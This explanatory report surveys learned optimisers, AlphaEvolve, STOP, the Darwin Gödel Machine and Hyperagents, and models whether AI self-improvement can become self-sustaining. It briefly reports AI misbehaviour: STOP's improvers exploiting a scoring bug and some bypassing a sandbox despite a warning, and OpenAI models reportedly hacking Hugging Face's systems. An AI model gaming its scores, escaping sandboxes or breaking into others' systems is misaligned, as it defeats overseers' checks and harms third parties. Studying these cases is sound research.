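The team then used VeLO to train the 2020 architecture in the same setup. This time the new optimiser kept improving over three days and matched a tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks, but it got no further. It was apparently weaker than VeLO, which had beaten tuned Adam on all 83 of its small tasks. The comparison is rough, since the new optimiser had an older design and was trained for three days, compared with four weeks for VeLO. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were not yet achievable.

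A gain at this stage would have helped the researchers a lot, because their meta-training took so much compute. The results also show why an optimiser that is good at ordinary training isn't automatically good at meta-training. Ordinary gradients come from exact derivatives on a batch of data, while meta-gradients are noisy estimates from whole training runs.

### The independent re-evaluation

Producing VeLO was worthwhile only if it saves other people more computation than it took to produce. If it halved the computation in every run, it would have to replace 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training to save as much as it used. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested whether such savings were realistic.

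They ran VeLO and five standard optimisers, which used default settings, on four MLCommons workloads: classifying images, reconstructing medical scans, predicting molecular properties and predicting clicks on advertisements. For each workload, the team set a target and measured how long each optimiser took to reach it. An optimiser that was the fastest on all four would score 1, and one that reached none of the targets would score 0.

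| Optimiser | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO, told the full length | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the length | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adam reduced the training loss much faster than VeLO, even though VeLO was trained to reduce that loss. Setting VeLO to finish at 75% of the time budget hardly changed its training scores. The choice of targets therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although they came from results at 75% of the budget and VeLO lowers the loss most at the end of a run.

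The stated length also affected the results. With the full length, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but not on the advertisement task, and with 75% of the length the reverse happened. Rezk and colleagues therefore reject the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters.

VeLO did better on validation data, which the models had not trained on, and had the best scores in both validation columns when the training length it was given was 75% of the actual length. This is good for users, who care more about results on new data. Rezk and colleagues suspect this is because VeLO fitted the training data less closely, which reduced overfitting. The image results are consistent with that. In the test with a fixed time budget, VeLO had a higher training loss than Adam (0.086 against 0.048) but also a higher validation accuracy (72.9% against 69.9%). A baseline with tuned hyperparameters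 reached 77.5%, so VeLO's lead was over optimisers whose settings were poor for validation accuracy.

The two teams' results differ partly because they compared VeLO with different baselines. The VeLO team tuned Adam over 20 trials within a fixed range, and Rezk and colleagues suggest that their own default learning-rate schedule may have been better. Four workloads are too few to establish how well VeLO performs across machine learning, but they show that its large speed-ups on small tasks don't carry over reliably.

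### Cheaper meta-training: Celo, Celo2 and related work

Limiting what a learned optimiser has to learn can make it more reliable. In *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers*, Almeida, Winter and colleagues (2021) kept a hand-designed optimiser and trained a network to adjust its hyperparameters a few times during each run. Their system, built at OpenAI, reportedly doubled training speed on the ImageNet image dataset. It made training 2.5 times as fast on a language-modelling task that used over 100,000 times as much computation as the tasks the system was trained on.

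Later work has mostly tried to meta-train optimisers with less compute than VeLO needed. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained their optimiser, Celo, in only 24 GPU-hours and report that it beat tuned standard optimisers on a range of new tasks. µLO uses the *maximal update parametrisation*, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and step sizes with a network's width. The rules are meant to make what works on a narrow network also work on a wide one, so that meta-training can use small models.

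Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky write in *Celo2* (2026) that this generation of optimisers saved a great deal of computation but lost some performance compared with VeLO. The original Celo failed on large tasks because it learned a schedule for the step size as well as an update rule. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and learns only the update rule, a network with eight units per layer. The software rescales each update to a standard size, so the network can't destabilise a large model with a badly scaled step.

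Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours, which is some 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though the chips differ. Celo2 was meta-trained on tiny networks that classified images of 8 × 8 pixels, but it remained stable when used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger. The paper describes it in one place as better than VeLO and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and in another as competitive with them. On an ImageNet task with 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

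It is less clear how much of this comes from the learned part. Celo2 also uses a technique from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser, which evens out each update across directions so that a few don't dominate. The team compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed from it only in applying the technique to the learned update instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the final loss was 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for this version of Celo2, a difference too small to matter in practice. The standard version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679.

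Celo2 also uses more memory than Adam and takes about 1.3 times as long to run as its simpler version, which is as fast as Adam. Celo2 still needs tuning. The team usually tried seven learning rates for each optimiser and reported the best result.

Because Celo2 takes so little compute to train, it could make self-training experiments much easier to repeat. A hundred generations at 4.5 GPU-hours each would take 450 GPU-hours, or less than three days on eight GPUs. But Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on language models, image classification and Atari games, not on training another learned optimiser.

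### Use in large models

Software was once one obstacle to wider use because VeLO was written for JAX, Google's machine-learning framework. *PyLO* (2025) presents a library that brings VeLO and a simpler learned optimiser to PyTorch, which is more widely used. The library's specialised GPU code cuts the computing overhead by 86% to 88% compared with a straightforward PyTorch version, and the library can train a transformer with a billion parameters on a single A100 processor.

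Neither the VeLO paper nor *Celo2* names a frontier model trained with a learned optimiser. In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues wrote that learned optimisers had seen "limited practical adoption" and that large-scale training often still relied on Adam. They hope their method will eventually be good enough to train foundation models directly. AI companies don't always disclose how they train their models, so some may have used learned optimisers without saying so.

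## AlphaEvolve and self-rewriting programs: search whose results feed back

Unlike VeLO, AlphaEvolve has a documented role in training a frontier model. Google DeepMind presented the system in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to rewrite programs so that they score higher, and one of those programs helps train Gemini.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve resembles autoresearch, except that it builds on a whole collection of earlier programs and not just on the best one so far. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop:

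1. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The starting program can be very crude.
2. The software draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini writes an edit, which consists of a piece of the old code and the code that should replace it.
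4. The software applies the edit and scores the new program. Cheap tests come first, so a bad program never reaches the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The prompt serves the same purpose as the record of trials in OptFormer, but it contains programs instead of settings. Two models write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and produces most of the ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better one.

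The database has to keep varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that proves useful later. To test the database's value, Novikov and colleagues gave Gemini the same starting program every time on two mathematical problems, and the results were clearly worse. Results on one of the problems were also worse when a single small model wrote all the edits, so AlphaEvolve should benefit from a better Gemini.

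### One kernel and 1% of Gemini's training time

Training a model like Gemini consists largely of multiplying matrices. A *kernel*, a small program written for a particular chip, multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip's memory. Engineers can run a tuner for every new shape, which interrupts their work, or write a rule that picks a tile size for any shape, which is hard to do well.

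AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule. The team collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel. They scored each candidate rule by its measured running time on Google's TPU chips, using half of the shapes, and kept the other half for a final test. Because the rule only decides how to divide the work, a bad rule could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its output wrong.

The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The difference between these numbers comes from the kernel's share of the total. If a component takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

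new time = (1 − f) + f/s

With s = 1.23, the kernel takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. For that to reduce total time by 1%, f must be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. This estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded and the 23% is an average over many shapes.

By the same formula, the kernel's share of the training time falls to about 4.4% after the first improvement, so another 23% speed-up would save 0.8% instead of 1%. Even if the kernel took no time, the saving would be only 5.3% of the original total. To keep cutting the training time by 1% per round, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other components with room for improvement.

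The search took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had previously needed several months. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks. A full round of the feedback loop takes much longer than the search, "on the order of months" according to Novikov and colleagues, because the faster kernel can only help AlphaEvolve through a later Gemini model. They call the gains so far moderate.

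The kernel speeds up training but multiplies the same matrices as before, so a Gemini trained with it is no better at writing edits. AlphaEvolve improves only if Google uses the saved time to train more or try more ideas, and nobody has measured that effect. The loop is closed in the sense used earlier, because AlphaEvolve's output speeds up the training of its own model's successor. But a single measured gain isn't enough to tell whether the loop is self-sustaining.

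AlphaEvolve also improved other parts of Google's computing system. Its new scoring rule for Borg, the job scheduler, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle on machines that have run out of either memory or processor time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% for a model running on GPUs. It removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, although software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

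People still choose the problems, write the scoring functions and design the search, but AlphaEvolve improves one part of its own procedure. Gemini also writes instructions for the prompts, and these evolve in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues suggest improving AlphaEvolve more directly by training the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help, but they do not report having tried this.

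### Later results, and the work around the search

Google has not published a newer figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud was still citing the 23% and 1% figures when it offered AlphaEvolve to outside customers in December 2025, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, gives no update.

The review describes wider use of AlphaEvolve, which is now a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. That is a much larger gain than Gemini's 1%, but the review doesn't report how well optimised Klarna's training was beforehand, and Gemini's was probably harder to improve.

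These searches need a lot of human preparation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The team usually built a test environment, did a small run, worked out why the results on new data lagged behind the score, fixed the problem and ran a larger search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

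### STOP: an improver applied to its own code

AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays mostly the same from one round to the next. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made that procedure the thing to improve. Their *improver* is a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, has a language model write several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take its own source as input:

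1. The improver receives its own code, together with a score for improvers.
2. The language model writes new versions of the improver.
3. The software tests each version by having it improve solutions to ordinary tasks. The average score of those solutions is the version's own score, which the team calls its *meta-utility*.
4. The best version becomes the new improver and carries out the next round.

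A self-rewriting improver makes many calls to the language model. If it tests ten versions of itself, and each version makes ten calls on each of five tasks, the tests alone take 500 calls per round.

The main task was learning parity with noise. The program sees strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the first improver reached about 61% accuracy, and average accuracy over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

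With GPT-3.5, the first improver did slightly better, at 65%, but performance fell as it rewrote itself. Only three of its 25 runs (12%) gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. One version randomly replaced text in some lines, which did little harm to a short solution but could break the longer improver. Such damage matters more when a program rewrites itself than in ordinary tuning, because the damaged program carries out the next round. Mixtral, an open model, also got worse, but more slowly, because most of its changes were harmless edits to prompts and comments.

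Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, unchanged, on five new tasks. It beat the first improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 had written several well-known search methods into its improvers, including genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and a version of upper confidence bound, the rule that Vizier uses.

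The loop also exploited mistakes in the scoring. An early scoring function allowed programs to return predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which produced accuracies above 1,000%. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42% of them bypassed a sandbox that limited what the code could do. A warning in the code did not reduce the rate.

STOP changes only the code around the language model and leaves the model's weights fixed, so Zelikman and colleagues say it is not full recursive self-improvement. With GPT-4 it is a closed loop in the sense used here, since each improver produces the next, but the gains over a few rounds are too noisy to show that the loop is self-sustaining. The team also notes that an improver can be better at the tasks without being better at improving itself.

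### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration goes like this:

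1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance.
2. The language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which gives a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

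After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing a solution.

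A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model fees. Only the agent's code changed during the run, while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed.

A rise of 30 points is too large to be due to chance, because the strongest agents were tested on 200 tasks, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best agent from SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, so the agents had not merely adapted to one benchmark. The new code also raised scores with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the rise was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

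Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evolved agents were better at improving agents, which a higher score alone doesn't show. They ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its early improvements soon tapered off, and the full system ended with better agents. This is good evidence that the loop is closed, because the evolved agents produced better successors than the original could. However, the agents could improve only how they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so further gains would shrink as they approached the limits of that model. The team suggests rewriting the model's training program as future work.

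The archive mattered too. In another version, each new agent replaced the last, so a bad change made every later one harder.

### Hyperagents: is skill at a task also skill at self-improvement?

The DGM relies on an overlap between the skill its benchmark tests and the skill needed to change an agent. Both are coding, so an agent that improves at one should improve at the other. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this will often fail in other domains. If the benchmark were poetry, an agent that became a better poet would not necessarily become better at rewriting its own code. The paper, which two of the DGM's creators, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, worked on, also criticises the DGM's step for proposing changes, which people designed for coding and the agents cannot edit.

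A *hyperagent* is a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. The team kept the DGM's archive and ran each method five times on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks after 100 iterations.

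| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The original DGM failed on both tasks. Hyperagents scored higher than a DGM that people had adapted by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they did about as well without the human work. On Polyglot they reached 26.7%, slightly below the DGM's 30.7%.

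The rise from zero on paper review also looks larger than it is, because the first agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing between acceptance and rejection would score about 0.5, so much of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format.

A further experiment directly measured how well meta agents could improve other agents. The team took meta agents from finished runs, stopped them from changing themselves, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The first meta agent and agents from the hand-adapted DGM typically produced no improvement. The evolved hyperagents produced large gains, nearly all of which came from the meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. These hyperagents had developed general aids such as a lasting memory and a record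 of which changes had worked.

This supports the criticism of the DGM outside coding, where its agents had become better at their tasks but not at improving other agents. It does not contradict the DGM's own result, in which both skills involved coding. The first grading agent again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the hyperagents' gain may come from knowing how to fix the format.

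The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses the same gap by changing how the search picks parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it measures an agent's whole *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with a modest score of its own can be a good parent if its descendants do well.

Hyperagents can change more of the improvement process than STOP or the DGM, but the language model's weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed. Improvements do feed back into the process that produces later ones, and the olympiad experiment is the most direct evidence from any of these systems that an improved version is better at producing improvements. But it compares the first meta agent with evolved ones and doesn't show whether the gains grew or shrank along the way. The team also found that improvements from one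 run could build on those from another, but it does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

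## Whether gains from better optimisation can compound

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would be better than people at every intellectual task. Cunningham and colleagues quote his claim that such "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Applied to optimisers, the argument is that a better optimiser trains a better model, which makes a better optimiser, and so on.

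This loop works only if a better optimiser produces a better model, and that model then improves the optimiser. To sustain itself, the loop also needs gains that don't shrink with each round, which Good assumed it would have. Cunningham and colleagues respond that the intelligence explosion may not happen if new ideas get harder to find, or if the process runs short of something the machine can't supply.

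### From the optimiser to the model and back

Better optimisers produce better models, but the measured gains are small. TPE improved Karpathy's small language model by about 1.4%, and AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Better models improve optimisers less reliably than better optimisers improve models. A better image classifier does not improve the tuner that chose its learning rate. If the tuner is a language model, a stronger one can help. But in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, switching from Qwen to Claude only raised the settings-only agent's performance to that of TPE, which contains no language model.

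Some self-improvement loops also need a minimum level of skill before they work. STOP, for example, failed when it used GPT-3.5. VeLO could not train a successor with the same design as itself.

### The share of the work that tuning takes up

Suppose tuning makes up a share s of the work of developing a model, and a better optimiser makes it k times as fast. By the same reasoning as for Gemini's kernel, the whole project then speeds up by a factor of

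1/(1 − s + s/k)

With s = 0.1 and k = 2, the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Even if tuning took no time, the factor would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

No laboratory has published its value of s. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. Some of those experiments were tuning, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many. If tuning made up 30% of the work, the limit would be 1.43.

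Anthropic has already met the same limit in programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so fast that human review has become the constraint.

### Adding up the rounds

Repeatedly speeding up the same task brings smaller gains each time. After the first doubling of tuning speed, tuning is only 5.3% of the remaining work, so a second doubling speeds up the work as a whole by 2.7% and a third by 1.4%, each about half the previous gain.

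Logarithms make such a series easy to add up, because they add where speed-ups multiply. A logarithmic gain of 0.05 is a speed-up of about 5%. If the first round's logarithmic gain is g, and each later gain is r times the one before, the total is

g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

With g = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.10, a factor of 1.11. This matches the limit for a tuner that takes no time, as expected. With r = 0.9, the total is 0.50, a factor of 1.65. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop is self-sustaining.

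| r | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | 1.11 | 1.65 | None |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 2.22 | None |

The last three rows are almost the same after two rounds. To tell r = 0.9 from r = 1, a laboratory would have to distinguish a second-round gain of 4.5% from one of 5%. The experiments described so far are too noisy for that. TPE's results in the first Ferreira comparison varied between seeds by about 13% of its total gain, while these two second-round gains differ by only 10%.

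The same problem affects longer trends. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely because its curves show no flattening so far. But a process with r = 0.9 also shows little flattening in its first few rounds.

Gains that shrink each round can still add up to much more than the first one. If each gain is r times the one before, with r below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) times the first gain. That is twice the first gain for r = 0.5 and ten times for r = 0.9.

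### The best point in a fixed search space

A fixed list of settings has a best combination, and no optimiser can beat it. If the image classifier can reach at most 0.76 and the current tuner finds settings that score 0.75, no future tuner can improve the score by more than 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* turns this into a model. It defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. In its simplest version, progress gets harder at the rate

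2/(X − x)

where x is the current capability and X is the most that the current approach can reach.

A loop can sustain itself for a while and then stop, even if nothing about the feedback changes. With X = 1 and a feedback strength of 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 at x = 0, 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 0.6, after which the loop fades.

The main reply is that agents can raise X by widening the search space, as one did when it reused a single block of Karpathy's model eight times. If such a discovery raised X from 1 to 2 when x was 0.6, the reproduction number would rise from 1 to 3.5. But a larger space also contains more bad programs, and each one takes a trial to rule out.

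Agents also can't widen every part of the space equally well. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to help most where results are easy to check, such as the speed of a finished model, and less with new architectures. In one of their examples, two necessary processes each take half the computation, and AI improves only one. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to the same process can never take the whole past 2. They call this a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved process takes up nearly all the computation.

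An agent that could also choose new objectives would be harder to limit, since it could work on whichever part was slowing the rest. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own models, and picking a good next experiment is easier than choosing a research programme's aims.

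### The computation that trials use

A better tuner needs fewer trials, but it can't keep halving the number for long. Six halvings reduce 100 trials to one or two. After that, the only way to save more is to use less compute on each trial, for example by stopping bad runs early or by predicting results from old records, as OmniPred does.

It isn't clear whether better research can generally make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate how far researchers and experimental computing can replace each other in AI development, but its findings were inconclusive. If research can't replace computing, the supply of processors would soon limit the gains from better optimisers.

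Gains from better optimisation could also compound through revenue, because a company with better models can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model, but expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. Buying more chips also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a steady gain per round may come more from new hardware than from better optimisers.

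### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to the large one, because no laboratory can train its largest model a hundred times to find a good learning rate. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of text. A model with 1% of the parameters, trained on 1% of the text, needs a ten-thousandth of the computation, so 100 trials on it add 1% to the computation used for the large run.

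The best learning rate usually changes with a model's size, so copying it from a small model to a large one can fail. The maximal update parametrisation, which some learned optimisers use, gives rules for adjusting it. With Adam, for instance, the learning rate of the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to their width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096, because the network is 16 times as wide. Another method is to tune models of several sizes, fit a curve to the best values and extend it to the large model.

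Both methods can go wrong. The width rule alone doesn't determine how to change a setting for a longer run, and an extended curve is least certain at the far end, where the expensive model is. Results described earlier illustrate the risk. A program tuned for ten minutes of training fell behind the original within an hour, and VeLO did worse once models passed about 500 million parameters.

A search on small models can also miss good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If that is right, some improvements help mostly large models. A search on a small model would discard a change that made it 1% worse, even if the same change made a large model 20% better.

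Gains that are lost between a small model and a large one weaken the compounding loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the reproduction number is proportional to the fraction of each improvement that survives into the next system. If the number would be 1.2 with everything carried over, losing 20% of each gain reduces it to 0.96. Because that is below 1, the loop fades instead of sustaining itself.

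### Private records and imperfect scores

Most good tuning records are private, including Google's Vizier data. This limits outsiders more than Google, which can train on its own records. Artificial problems make up for some of the missing data, as TabPFN and ZeroShotOpt show.

Secrecy slows compounding across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a group of laboratories can have a self-sustaining loop even if none of them has one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining loop. If they stop sharing, both fall back to 0.7.

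Another limit is that an optimiser improves whatever it measures, which may not be what its users want. Suppose a tuner picks the best of 100 candidates by their loss on held-out text. If the losses are normally distributed, the winner's loss will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. If lower loss has a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness, the winner will on average be only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness.

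Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could get rapidly better at optimising training code while its usefulness elsewhere grew no faster than before.

### The 2026 evidence on AI research as a whole

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research. The figures cover programming, experiments and analysis together, and none measures the speedup from tuning alone.

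Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives the share of work at each level of a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least does large parts of a task under close direction.

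The company based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work overall would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The rest of the work is probably faster too, but the index doesn't show by how much.

Anthropic has been more cautious about speed. Its August Risk Report found that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

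Newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw details of training, computing capacity and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own benchmark index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3.

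METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and says that growth in computing capacity doesn't explain it. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would put the pace at about 1.7 times the old one. That is consistent with the Risk Report's "not yet twice as fast".

In informal Slack polls, some employees gave much higher estimates, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because making 52% of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole 1.9 times as fast.

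The METR study has serious weaknesses, and Diario Popular lists several:

- Anthropic could censor the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.
- The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. These are the narrow capabilities that should speed up first.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by comparison.

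Even a real doubling of the pace wouldn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. Anthropic's researchers still use its models mainly as assistants, and a good assistant could raise the pace once without raising it any further. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace, or at least hold it without more chips and staff.

OpenAI is also trying to automate research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, mentions an early September post in which OpenAI gave updates on this work and said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Such a pause lengthens the time between models.

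Ghaffary quotes Anthropic's statement that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves", and reports that the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. But in a paper dated the same week, Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this feedback can yet sustain an acceleration by itself.

Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback in which models help produce better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's statement is easy to defend under the first definition, but Cunningham and colleagues test for something closer to the second.

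### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency. The value is 1.
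2. **The effect of better models on research effort.** Nobody has measured this directly.
3. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which gives a value of 6.5 in logarithmic terms.

The product has to exceed 1, so the second quantity must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, a model that is one point better raises research effort by about 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, and that efficiency gain improves the model by another point.

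The team made a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found no clear benefit to engineers' productivity, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger.

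By the same arithmetic, each point at 9% leads to about 0.56 of another point, and the series totals 2.3 points. So the loop could more than double the effect of an improvement without sustaining itself. This fits METR's finding that AI use has sped up Anthropic's progress.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% figure exceeds the threshold.

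But other uncertainties make compounding less likely. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At a factor of 2, the effect is only 4.4% per point. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

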